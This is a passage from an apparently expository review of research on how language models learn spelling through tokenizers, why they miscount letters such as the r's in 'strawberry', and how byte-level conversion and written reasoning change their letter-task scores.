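These differences fit the explanation well. The tokenizer always joined the space to the first letter before doing anything else, so that letter had no influence on where the cuts fell, and the probes could only guess it. The third letter is next to the following token, and whether the tokenizer cut there depended partly on that letter. In tokens without a space, the first and third letters both border another token, and the probes identified both more easily than the second. Sato and Sasano also counted which pairs of letters the tokenizer separated, and found that it separated low-ranking pairs more often.

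A model can thus learn something about letters from purely random text, as long as a tokenizer with fixed rules has split it into tokens. In this case, the model learns from a property of its own tokenizer that has nothing to do with English.

### English spelling inside words

English spelling patterns limit where letters can appear in a word. English words rarely begin with "ck", and "tch" and "dge" usually follow short vowels, as in "catch" and "badge". When a tokenizer cuts a word in the middle, the letters before the cut limit which letters can come after it.

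Sato and Sasano isolated this effect by cutting normal English text into pieces of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "_ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". These cuts fall in the same places whatever the letters are, so they carry no information about merge rules. For comparison, the researchers tested an ordinary byte-pair tokenizer on tokens of up to three letters:

| Tokenizer | Pieces at the start of a word | Pieces inside a word |
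|---|---|---|
| Three-letter pieces | 50.1% | 80.3% |
| Byte-pair encoding | 75.3% | 86.2% |

The paper attributes the 30-point difference in the top row to English spelling, because only the pieces inside a word follow other letters of the same word. It attributes the 25-point advantage of byte-pair encoding at the start of a word to merge rules.

The 80.3% is good evidence that letter patterns matter, although tokens this short are the easiest to probe. The 50.1% is harder to explain. Spelling limits letters in both directions, so the last letter of "_ent" should affect what comes next, just as the first letter of "erp" affects what can come before. Some pieces that start words are also whole words, such as "the" and "was", so the model could also have used their meaning and grammar. These clues should raise the score at least slightly above chance, and the paper does not explain why they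 didn't. Without an explanation, the 25-point difference is weaker evidence for merge rules than the experiment with random letters.

### Meaning and grammar

Some letter combinations go with particular meanings. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" all have to do with sliding, and "grab", "grasp" and "grip" with holding. Words with related meanings get similar embeddings, so a probe trained on "slip" and "slide" has a good chance of correctly predicting that "slope" contains an l.

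Sato and Sasano measured how much the probes depend on such clusters, using the whole-word model, in which the tokenizer plays no part. They grouped words by the letter just before the one they were probing for, and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. If the probe for l trained on words with "sl", for example, its test words had l only after other letters. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3%, or to 57.8% when they grouped words by the letter after the target instead.

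The drop shows that words that share a pair of letters also tend to have similar embeddings. Sound and meaning may not be the reason, because grammar can have the same effect. Adverbs such as "quickly" and "slowly" share the pair "ly" and appear in similar places in a sentence.

To test grammar separately, Sato and Sasano removed word endings from the training text. When they reduced words to their dictionary forms, so that "books" became "book" and "walked" became "walk", the probes scored 58.2%. When they also removed endings such as "ly", "ful" and "tion", the probes scored 57.3%. Sato and Sasano report these as drops of 3.0 and 3.9 points from the whole-word model's 61.2%, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the models in this test used whole words or byte-pair tokens. If they used byte-pair tokens, the right comparison is with 66.7%, and the drops are 8.5 and 9.4 points.

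Kaushal and Mahowald had earlier tested how well probes could predict a token's letters without its embedding, using only its part of speech and a label showing whether it named something such as a person or a place. Part of speech can help because about 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a guess that an adverb contains a y will usually be right.

The probes had an average F1 of 52.3 with labels from SpaCy, a standard language-processing program, and 49.7 with randomly assigned labels. SpaCy works on whole words and labels fragments such as "icion" poorly. Kaushal and Mahowald therefore trained their own labelling program on GPT-J's embeddings, and the probes scored 61.2 with its labels.

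Grammar's contribution probably lies between these two figures. SpaCy's labels are too crude for many tokens. The other program's labels are probabilities computed from the embeddings, so they could contain some information about spelling that is not grammatical. Even the higher figure is far below the scores for GPT-J's full embeddings, which were at least 83 for every letter.

The grammar-only probes did best on s, y and e, which are common in English endings. The probes on the full embeddings also used endings. The y probe was most confident about "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically". But the full-embedding probes did only slightly better on s than on other letters, whereas the grammar-only probes did much better on it. If grammar were GPT-J's main source of information about spelling, we would expect a similar gap in both.

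### The same word in different pieces

Typos, capitals and spaces can give one word many tokenizations, as they did with "dictionary". A model will predict text better if it treats them all as the same word. It could memorise the variants one by one, but if it has learned how the tokens are spelled, it can also handle typos it has never seen. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that this is one reason models learn spelling.

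The estimate of more than 200 tokenizations for a long word comes from 466 common words in a sixth of the text used to train GPT-J. Capitalization accounts for about six tokenizations per word, and differences in the surrounding spaces bring the number to about 13 or 18 (the paper gives both figures). Most of the variety must therefore come from misspellings and other variants.

To test whether variety helps, Kaushal and Mahowald added more of it. For a chosen share of words, they replaced the usual tokens with a random pair from the same vocabulary. "Schematics" is normally "sche" + "mat" + "ics", but it could become "schema" + "tics" or "schematic" + "s". They trained embeddings on the resulting text with an older and simpler method, which predicts each token from the ones around it, and then probed them for letters:

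| Training text | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole words | 60.6 |
| GPT-J's usual tokens | 63.2 |
| 5% of words cut at random | 66.0 |
| 10% | 65.6 |
| 20% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 62.3 |

A little extra variety improved the results, but a lot made them worse. Kaushal and Mahowald think this is because their corpus was small, so too much variety made each token too rare. The largest gain was under three points but was consistent across repeated runs. They left open whether the result would apply to real language models.

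Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) showed in *StochasTok* that randomly splitting tokens in the training text helps models, at least small ones, learn spelling. They tokenized text in the usual way, then repeatedly picked a token at random and, where possible, split it into two smaller tokens from the same vocabulary. In their standard setting, they attempted one split for every ten tokens. They trained one model with 50 million parameters on this text and another on ordinary tokens.

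The researchers then fine-tuned both models, with ordinary tokens, on multiple-choice questions about letters, such as which of "reason", "step", "continent" and "their" has the most n's. The model trained with random splitting quickly became almost perfect, while the ordinary one never reached high accuracy. Random splitting helped a model with 275 million parameters in a similar way.

The models also seem to have learned something more general than a list of answers. In another test, the fine-tuning questions were only about strings up to half as long as the word that contained them, and the test questions were about longer ones. The model trained with random splitting was still nearly perfect, but the ordinary model did much worse than on the familiar questions.

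Sims and colleagues found a likely reason in the hidden states of the model trained with random splitting. When they split the same word in different ways, its hidden states became more alike from layer to layer, which did not happen in the ordinary model. They also split the phrase "The chef sighed and put the" in six different ways and had each model continue it. In five of the six cases, the model trained with random splitting wrote that the chef put a dish on the table. The ordinary model's continuations varied widely, and some made no sense.

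An ordinary model that had already trained for 30,000 steps also became nearly perfect on the letter questions after just 2,000 more steps with random splitting. Training it for 2,000 more steps with ordinary tokens instead did not have this effect.

These results support Kaushal and Mahowald's idea that variety teaches spelling, but they also suggest that it is not a full explanation. The ordinary model's training text came from the web and presumably included typos and capitals, yet this natural variety was not enough. Large models train on far more text and may learn more from its variety, but the experiments do not test this.

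### Line breaks and the length of tokens

Some evidence concerns how long a token is and not which letters it contains. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a model that trains on them has to predict where each line will end. For example, the opening of the Gettysburg Address looks like this with at most 40 characters per line:

Four score and seven years ago our  
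fathers brought forth on this continent,

The first line has 34 characters. If "fathers" had five letters or fewer, the word and the space before it would have fitted on that line. So a reader who knew the width limit and the lengths of the other words, but could not see the letters, could infer that "fathers" has at least six letters. Other line breaks would narrow down its length further.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicts line breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. It received no character counts, so it must have learned the lengths of its tokens during training.

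The researchers found those lengths in the embeddings. When they averaged the embeddings of all tokens of each length, from 1 to 14 characters, the averages lay roughly on a circle. From there the model's calculation has several steps:

1. Attention in the first layer estimates how many characters the current line has so far. It multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by about four, the average length, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The second layer makes the estimate more precise.
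2. The model counts the characters between earlier line breaks to work out the width limit, and compares this limit with the current count.
3. It compares the space that is left with the length of the word it expects to write next. If the word is too long, it predicts a line break.

In one example, lines were limited to 50 characters. The current line already had 42, and the next word, "aluminum.", needed ten more, counting its space and full stop. The model gave a line break a probability of 79%. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced its internal count with the average state for a different count, its prediction changed accordingly. They could also mislead the model by inserting "@@" into the text without changing the length of the line. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting, and the model had apparently learned this convention and applied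 it where it did not belong.

This is strong evidence that the model knows and uses the lengths of its tokens. It is weaker evidence about where the model learned them, because Gurnee and colleagues studied a finished model and did not train another one without wrapped text. Models could learn something about length from other patterns, such as that very common words tend to be short. But those patterns give only a rough idea, and predicting line breaks requires fairly exact lengths.

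Small models can learn the skill. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found it in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which uses their line-wrapping test on open models, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

### Adding up weak clues

None of these patterns identifies a letter with certainty, but weak clues can add up quickly. Suppose we want to know whether a token ends in q, and can see only which tokens come after it. Let us say that 0.2% of all tokens end in q. After a token that does, the next token begins with u 95% of the time, and after any other token it does so 3% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, each time we see the token followed by a u, the odds that it ends in q are multiplied by 0.95/0.03, or about 32:

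| Times followed by u | Odds that it ends in q | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 to 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.063 to 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 2.0 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

After a token has been seen once with a u after it, it is still unlikely to end in q, because so few tokens end in q that most u's come after other letters. After three such cases, it almost certainly ends in q. If the token then appeared once without a u after it, the probability that it ends in q would fall to about 77%.

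If a tokenizer split words into three-letter pieces, the tokens that follow "inq" would be evidence that it ends in q. It would split "delinquent" into "del", "inq", "uen" and "t", and "relinquish" into "rel", "inq", "uis" and "h", so "inq" would come before a token that starts with u both times. An ordinary byte-pair tokenizer would probably merge q and u early because they so often occur together, so few of its tokens would end in q.

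The calculation assumes that the sightings are independent. "Delinquent" and "delinquency" share most of their letters, so seeing "inq" in both is weaker evidence than seeing it in "delinquent" and "relinquish". Training adjusts the embeddings a little after each prediction instead of doing this calculation explicitly, but small tendencies can accumulate over billions of tokens.

A more serious problem is that we assumed we knew which tokens begin with u, but a model has to learn this too. Part of its evidence that "uen" and "uis" begin with the same letter is that both follow "inq". Despite this circularity, the model can learn together which tokens end in q and which begin with u. "Inq", "seq" and "thq" are followed by similar tokens, and "uen", "uis" and "uak" follow similar tokens, so the embeddings within each set can come to have something in common.

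But this only groups tokens that share a letter, without connecting the groups to the letters' names. The single-letter token "u" may well belong to the same group as "uen", since the tokenizer sometimes leaves a u by itself. Even then, a model can't learn from the pattern that people write "u" when asked for the first letter of "uen". To learn that, it needs text in which people discuss letters themselves.

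Researchers supply the letter names when they train a probe, so a good probe score shows that the model groups tokens by letter, but not that it has names for those groups.

### Text that spells words out

Training text contains spellings in many forms. Some are explicit, such as a word written with spaces between its letters ("t h e"), or a forum post explaining that "separate" has an a in the middle. An acronym gives the first letters of several words, as in "North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO)". A hyphen at the end of a line splits a word in an unusual place. A typo followed by a correction puts two spellings of the same word close together.

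Alphabetical lists are less direct evidence, but they let a model infer part of an unfamiliar token's spelling from words whose spelling it has already learned. If the token comes between "low" and "newest" in such a list, it must begin with l, m or n. Lists of words that begin or end with a given letter link the letter's name to many tokens at once.

Sato and Sasano did not remove such material from their normal text, and they acknowledge that word lists and spelling rules may have contributed to their results. Such material cannot explain the scores on random letters, because the scrambling would also have destroyed any spelled-out words. It could have raised the scores on normal text. But spelled-out words should have helped as much with the beginnings of words as with the rest, and with three-letter pieces the probes could only guess the letters at the beginnings. This small model therefore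 seems to have learned little from explicit spellings.

Kaushal and Mahowald looked for signs that GPT-J had learned spelling from alphabetical lists. If these lists were the main source, their probes should detect the first letter of a token much more easily than the others. They detected the first letter 95.2% of the time and the second 94.5%. Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point with each further position, and it was still above chance ten or more letters into a token. Hiraoka and Inui's models spelled first letters best, which fits the list explanation a little better, but they also got most of the later letters right.

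If models mostly memorised explicit spellings, common tokens should be the easiest to probe, because a word like "the" has many chances to appear with its letters spaced out. Kaushal and Mahowald found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because people have more reason to spell out a rare word than a common one.

Explicit spellings could still be essential even if they are rare. Once a model has grouped its tokens by the letters they share, a few spelled-out words might be enough to link each group to its letters. This would fit the results of Ciaccio and colleagues, whose Pythia models needed practice questions about only 200 words before they could answer questions about many others.

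Spelling practice barely helped Liu and colleagues' T5 with common single-token words. T5 may not have grouped those tokens well enough to learn from the examples.

Sato and Sasano say they do not know which of these sources matter most in a large model. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters can memorise many more explicit spellings than nanoGPT, and it also trains on more typos, line breaks and rare words.

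The experiments on where spelling information comes from also used only English. Kaushal and Mahowald found information about letters in a multilingual model's embeddings for Arabic, Cyrillic and Devanagari (the script of Hindi), but they did not test how it got there. Grammar might reveal more about the letters in a language with more word endings than English. Rhymes and misspellings might give different clues in a language where spelling follows sound more closely.

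## Why can a model spell a word and still miscount its letters?

The best-known letter mistake is the claim that "strawberry" has two r's. Even the largest language models used to make it, and it has been discussed since about 2023. By November 2025, according to Rabe and colleagues, leading models answered the plain question correctly but could still fail on slight variations. They show failures from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini failed when the question misspelled the word with an extra r and included a confusing parenthesis. They picked these examples from a few attempts, so we can't tell how common the errors were.

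In January 2026 they also found signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. If so, a correct answer is no longer strong evidence that a model can count letters.

### Letter tasks in late 2026

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on a set of 14 English tasks called CUTE. Many of the tasks come in pairs, one about the letters in a word and the other about the words in a sentence. These are the model's scores when it had to answer at once, without any written reasoning:

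| Task | With letters | With words |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether one occurs | 83.8% | 100.0% |
| Delete one | 67.5% | 96.8% |
| Replace one | 37.2% | 96.5% |
| Insert one | 21.2% | 98.0% |
| Swap two | 11.0% | 76.8% |

The model also spelled every test word correctly and always joined spelled-out letters back into a word, so it had the spellings. Its scores with words show that it could also follow the instructions. It failed when it had to apply the instructions to letters it had not written down. When Zhang and colleagues let it reason in writing first, its average score over all 14 tasks rose from 75.2% to 89.4%.

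CUTE does not include counting, but *SyntaxBench* (2026) does. DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers, gave counts that averaged 0.03 too high on 200 English examples. It made no mistakes on 200 random examples.

For the strongest models, the evidence is less direct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. None of its 20 categories is specifically for counting letters. The closest has 24 questions on reordering, reversing and editing strings. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel got it wrong at least once.

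They arranged the questions in groups of four variants and measured how often a model answered all four correctly four times in a row. On mathematical and symbolic questions, which include the string tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 97.5%. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its score fell to 55.1%. This measure makes small error rates look large. A model that got each answer right 96% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 52%. Still, the drop fits the results for Qwen.

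So the leading models seem to make almost no errors on simple symbolic tasks when they reason first. Miscounting is now mainly a problem for small models and models that answer straight away.

### Counting in one step

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied models that have to answer immediately. They tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, along with versions further trained to follow instructions. A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and they took the most probable next token as the model's answer. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing among them would score 33%.

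The models scored close to that. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time, and the Llama models spread their answers about evenly over the three numbers, whatever the word. Most of the instruction-following versions alternated between "1" and "2" and got around 40% right.

Datta and colleagues also report that Qwen and Gemma did worse on vowels than on consonants, worse on words split into more tokens, and worse when the letter was at both ends of the word. These patterns may share one cause, because a model that always answers "1" would show all three even if it had no particular difficulty with vowels or word endings. Vowels repeat more often than most consonants, long words contain more repeated letters, and a letter at both ends of a word occurs at least twice. The Llama models, which did not favour any answer, did about equally badly everywhere.

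To find out whether the models had the information they needed, Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter at each layer. The probe had to predict how often its letter occurs, and they tested it on words it had not seen in training. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared three places in the prompt:

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single tokens (letters in that token only) | above 90% in the early layers |
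| Last token of the word | above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | below 80% |

The other models also scored above 80% at the word's last token in most layers. The probes could find the correct count even when the model then gave a wrong answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that models "frequently compute the correct answer internally yet fail to express it".

### The probability gap

They then looked for the place where the correct answer gets lost. A technique called the *logit lens* turns hidden states from earlier layers into probabilities in the same way as the last one, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. At each layer, Datta and colleagues calculated

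Δₚ = P(answer the model finally gives) − P(correct answer).

If the model's final answer is "1" and the correct answer is "2", a gap of 0.30 means "1" is 30 percentage points more probable than "2" at that layer.

The gap grew mainly in the final layer, which made the default answer about 30 points more probable in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 7 points more probable in the Llama model of the same size. Datta and colleagues call the parts responsible "negative circuits" because they think these parts suppress the correct answer.

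The measurements don't quite establish this, because Datta and colleagues took them only from about 100 cases in which the model answered wrongly. In a wrong answer, the chosen token is by definition more probable than the correct one, so the gap has to be positive in the final layer. It probably starts near zero, because the model is not yet predicting a number in the early layers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found that in five Llama and Qwen models, a digit first became the leading prediction at least three-quarters of the way through the layers. The gap must therefore grow late in the model, even if the model never had the correct count.

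The gap can also grow while the correct answer gains probability. Suppose a layer raises the wrong answer, "1", from 20% to 50% and the correct answer, "2", from 15% to 20%. The gap grows from 5 points to 30. Evidence of suppression would have to show that the correct answer's own probability falls.

A further experiment gives somewhat better evidence because it changed what the model computed. Datta and colleagues ran the Qwen model on one prompt, saved its hidden states, and inserted them one at a time while it processed another prompt with a different word or letter. If an inserted state moves the model towards the first prompt's answer, it carries information about that answer. No single attention head (one of the units that move information between positions) did this strongly and consistently. One late head instead lowered the model's preference for the correct answer, by 10 to 15%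 of the difference between the two prompts. So at least one part of this model seems to make correct answers less likely, but its effect is far too small to explain near-chance accuracy.

### Does the model compute the right count?

The gap between the probes' 80% and the models' 33% is less striking than it looks, because their tasks differed. The models had to choose between 1, 2 and 3. The probes were also given words without the letter, and Datta and colleagues included higher counts only where they could find 1,000 such words. For a rare letter such as q, the probe may only have had to decide whether the word contained it.

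The probes could also have used word length, as in the earlier tests that Sato and Sasano corrected. Datta and colleagues argue that they need no control for this because no word appears in both the training and the test set. That prevents the probe from memorising answers, but a probe that has learned that long words have more e's can still apply the rule to new words.

Acharya and colleagues make the same criticism and show that it matters. In their ordinary counting tasks, their probes did not reliably beat a baseline based on simple facts about each word, such as its length. They could measure a real signal only after they chose examples where those facts no longer helped.

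A probe for the letter r is trained to look for r's, but the model has to work out from the prompt which letter to look for. The hidden states could contain information about every letter in the word without the model having picked out the one it needs, so even a perfect probe score would not show that it had.

If a model counted the r's in a word, the count should be easier to read from its hidden states when the prompt asks about r than when it asks about e. Datta and colleagues do not report this comparison. In their prompts, the letter always came before the word, so a model could have started counting as soon as it reached the word. Acharya and colleagues found no sign of this in a related test. Putting the question before the word changed the hidden states at the word no more than an unrelated change to the preceding text did.

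Their results for word length show what better evidence would look like. At the word itself, the probes predicted length no better than a predictor that used only the word's set of letters. At the position where the model had to answer a question about length, the probes beat this predictor by an average of 38 percentage points across 16 models. The question evidently led the models to compute a length that the probes could not read earlier.

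So the probes suggest that the hidden states contain enough information to count letters better than the models do, but they can't establish that a model "computes the correct answer". A model might work out the right count and then override it, or it might never work it out and default to an answer such as "1". Datta and colleagues describe the answers as simple guessing strategies, which fits either explanation.

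They also say that larger models do no better, but their comparison stops at 9 billion parameters. That range is too narrow to show that the problem is independent of size, especially since Acharya and colleagues found that the information at the answer position increased with model size.

### Counting apples

One way to decide between the two accounts is to remove the part of the model that produces the wrong answer. If that part was overriding a correct count, the model should then give the correct count.

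Venkatesh tried this on a simpler task. He gave five small models a list consisting of the word "apple" ten times and asked how often it appeared. Each "apple" was a single token, so no knowledge of spelling was necessary. The answers depended on the model and on how he separated the words:

| Model | Separated by spaces | Separated by commas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 |
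| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 |

Three models thus failed to count items that were visible in their input. Llama-3.2-1B did count correctly when the list consisted of the digit 1 or 0 instead of a word.

Venkatesh calls this a failure of *routing*, meaning that the correct count is in the model but does not reach the output. Part of his evidence is a probe that predicted the count almost perfectly from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B onwards. However, he trained and tested it on only 13 prompts, which repeated "apple" 3 to 15 times, and each additional "apple" also made the prompt one token longer. The probe could have done just as well by reading position in the text. Models have to track position anyway, so the probe's success is weak evidence that the model counted the repetitions.

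In Llama-3.2-1B, Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to one block of neurons in layer 14 of 16. For every list he checked with between 8 and 15 apples, the leading number was 12 before this block and 8 after it. So for most of the lists, the block replaced one wrong number with another. When he switched it off, the model answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 apples and 16 for lists of 12 and 15. This corrected none of the wrong answers, and the model now miscounted the list of 8, which it had previously got right.

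The same kind of experiment worked better in Llama-3.2-3B. Here Venkatesh replaced the output of a late block with its average output on lists of ten different words:

| Apples in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after the change | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

These answers are all off by at most one, and they mostly rise with the right number. This model seems to have had an approximate count available that the block normally overrode. Commas, line breaks and vertical bars had a similar effect and gave exactly the right answer for ten apples.

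The overruling account therefore has fairly good support for one model on one task, though the results for Llama-3.2-1B on that task count against it. None of these studies shows that removing late parts of a model makes it count letters correctly. Counting letters also takes an extra step, because the model must first extract them from its tokens.

### Writing the letters out first

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry", without a space in front, into "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the r's without writing out any steps, the model has to work out that these tokens contain one, none and two r's, and add the numbers, all in a single pass through its layers.

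Models spell well, and Hiraoka and Inui's layer-by-layer experiments showed that they can retrieve one letter at a time. If the model writes "s t r a w b e r r y" before counting, each letter becomes part of its input. The three r's, which were hidden inside two different tokens, are now three copies of the same token.

The model then still has to count ten visible tokens, and Venkatesh's apples show that this can go wrong. A running count makes it easier:

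| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

At each step, the model only has to check whether one letter is an r and, if so, add one to a number it has just written. It also gets a new pass through all its layers for every token it writes. The early layers can't use a hidden state from a late layer, but they can use a written number because the model reads it again as input.

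Writing things out could thus help because it makes the letters visible or because it gives the model more steps. Chinese lets us separate these two effects to some extent. Qwen3.8-27B's tokens for Chinese text average 3.84 bytes, and a Chinese character usually takes three, so many characters are already tokens of their own. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that the model was very bad at counting and locating Chinese characters when it had to answer at once:

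| Task | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Count characters | 12.0% | 93% |
| Give the character at a position | 23.0% | 96% |
| Give the position of a character | 22.0% | 95% |
| Reverse the text | 6.0% | 59% |

The extra steps evidently matter a great deal even when the tokenizer hides relatively little.

Visible letters also seem to help without extra reasoning. Liao and Shi (2026) tested this with rhymes in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*. They collected 200 pairs of words that rhyme although their last three letters differ, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 pairs that do not rhyme. They trained probes on a model's hidden states to distinguish the two kinds of pairs, once with the words written normally and once with slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became "b/o/y".

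The slashes improved the results for all six models in most layers. GPT-2's best score rose from 66.2% to 79.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 79.8% to 85.1%. The models were unchanged, so the improvement came from how the text was presented to them.

The rhyme scores are probably inflated. With ordinary words, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.5% on the embedding of the last token alone. That embedding contains no information about earlier text, so it can't show whether two words rhyme. The probe must have picked up on which words or endings tended to appear in the rhyming pairs. The slashes may also have made such clues easier to read. The test does not show whether the models would have answered questions about rhymes any better.

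Writing out intermediate steps can also go wrong. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases, most of them from small models, in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Reasoning can also go on for too long. On CUTE's word-deletion task, Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.8% when it answered at once but only 64% when it reasoned first. When reasoning, it wrote an average of 3,306 tokens per question and reached the length limit on 36 of 100 questions.

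### What direct access to letters changes

If hidden letters were the whole problem, it would be enough to give models the letters directly. Researchers have tried this in several ways.

Itzhak and Levy added spelling information only at the start of training, and it soon made no difference to how well their model predicted text, which was all they measured. The model could have become better at counting letters without becoming noticeably better at predicting text, because they trained it on English Wikipedia, where few sentences depend on how many r's a word has.

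Rabe and colleagues did measure letter skills. The spelling information in their embeddings comes from a separate list of numbers for each letter. If we leave out the letters' positions, the model adds these lists up, so the token "berry" gets

b + e + 2r + y,

divided by a constant. The number of r's is thus part of the input in about as simple a form as possible. To represent the order of the letters as well, the researchers changed part of each letter's list depending on its position, but most of the list stayed the same.

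They compared their largest model, which has 918 million parameters, with an ordinary model trained on the same text. The test had 2,450 questions about counting, 2,450 about the letter at a given position and 100 about reversing a word. Each prompt included three worked examples:

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% | +14.8 points |
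| Name the letter at a position | 10.3% | 16.2% | +5.9 points |
| Reverse the word | 0.0% | 0.0% | none |

Counting improved the most, as one would expect if the embeddings contain a sum of letters, but the model still miscounted nearly three times out of four. Both models typically answered the reversal questions by writing the word forwards, for example "wheat" instead of "taehw". Having the count in the input was not enough to make this small model report it, though a larger one might make better use of the same information.

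In another experiment, they gave each token the spelling of a different, randomly chosen token. The average prediction error was 2.912 for the ordinary model, 2.897 for the model with correct spellings, and 2.901 for the one with wrong spellings, so most of the small improvement in predicting text did not depend on the spellings being right. Their gains on standard benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence that ordinary models lack useful spelling information, and the apparent conflict with Itzhak and Levy's result is smaller.

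Other researchers have removed multi-letter tokens altogether. In *Nature* in October 2026, Benjamin Minixhofer and colleagues described a method for converting existing models to read and write bytes. LMU Munich, where one of them works, reports that the conversion takes less than 1% of the training such a model would normally need and largely preserves its performance. The converted models are substantially better at tasks such as spelling words backwards. Zhang and colleagues describe a model from the same group, Bolmo, as combining bytes into patches before its main layers process them, so those layers still do not work on single letters.

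Zhang and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that has no such grouping. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, kept its layers, and trained it for about a week on eight graphics processors. The model now receives English text as one token per letter. When it had to answer at once, it replaced letters correctly 71.2% of the time, up from 37.2%, and inserted them correctly 44.2% of the time, up from 21.2%. Its average on CUTE rose from 75.2% to 84.0%, a smaller gain than the original model got from written reasoning.

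The Chinese counting task shows the effects of bytes and reasoning side by side:

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokens | 12.0% | 93% |
| Bytes | 36.5% | 100% |

Bytes tripled the score of a model that answered immediately, but reasoning raised it far more, and with both the model answered all 100 questions correctly. The improvement from bytes may also come partly from the additional training, which included long dictionaries of Chinese characters and words. Zhang and colleagues ran each test only once, but the differences between the columns are much too large to be chance.

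The conversion also had drawbacks. The byte version needs a separate step for every letter, so it wrote English at about 24 characters per second, compared with 115 for the original on the same hardware. It also lost some of what the original had learned about Chinese characters. When asked which of four characters sounds the same as a given one, the original was right 96.5% of the time and the byte version 57.5%. With reasoning, the original reached 99% and the byte version 88%. A model can count the letters in its input step by step, but the bytes of a Chinese character don't show how to pronounce it. The original had learned pronunciations for its own tokens, and the byte version had to relearn much of that.

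## How well do models know their own tokenizer?

Sato and Sasano's random-letter experiments showed that a small model's embeddings can pick up traces of the merge rules. That doesn't mean a model can report where its tokenizer splits a word or how many tokens a text contains.

### Where does a token begin?

Some of GPT-3's spelling mistakes are mistakes about token boundaries. In *The “spelling miracle”*, Matthew Watkins looked closely at 80 tokens that GPT-3 had misspelled. Several were word fragments that GPT-3 spelled as if they were the whole word. Its spelling of "pected" began E-X-P-E-C-T. When Watkins removed the limit on answer length, GPT-3 wrote out "expected" for "pected", "author" for "uthor" and "appearance" for "earance".

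The same thing happened when the task was only to repeat a token. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, report that ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". They counted 241 tokens that it got wrong in roughly this way.

A person who reads "ysics" can see that the beginning is missing. The model instead receives a single number, which in training nearly always followed a token for the start of "physics". It has learned which word the fragment belongs to, but apparently can't reliably identify which part of the word the fragment covers.

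These 241 tokens make up less than half a percent of the vocabulary. The models repeated most other tokens without trouble, but that is weak evidence that they know the boundaries, because copying a token doesn't require knowing which characters it contains.

### How many tokens are there?

Token counts are harder to learn from the web than spellings because they depend on the tokenizer. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that the Fuyu model divides "antidisestablishmentarianism" into four tokens, while early Llama models divide it into nine. Tokenizers also change between versions of the same model family. A token count on a web page may therefore be correct for one model but wrong for the model being trained on that page.

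A model can still roughly estimate how many tokens a text will take without knowing its own tokenizer. If a puzzle's solution lists 4,095 moves at about ten tokens each, the whole list takes about 41,000 tokens.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers gave six reasoning models 270 problems that took between 7 and 4,095 moves. After each answer, they asked the model how many tokens the solution had required and divided its estimate by the actual number, so a ratio of 1 means the estimate was exactly right.

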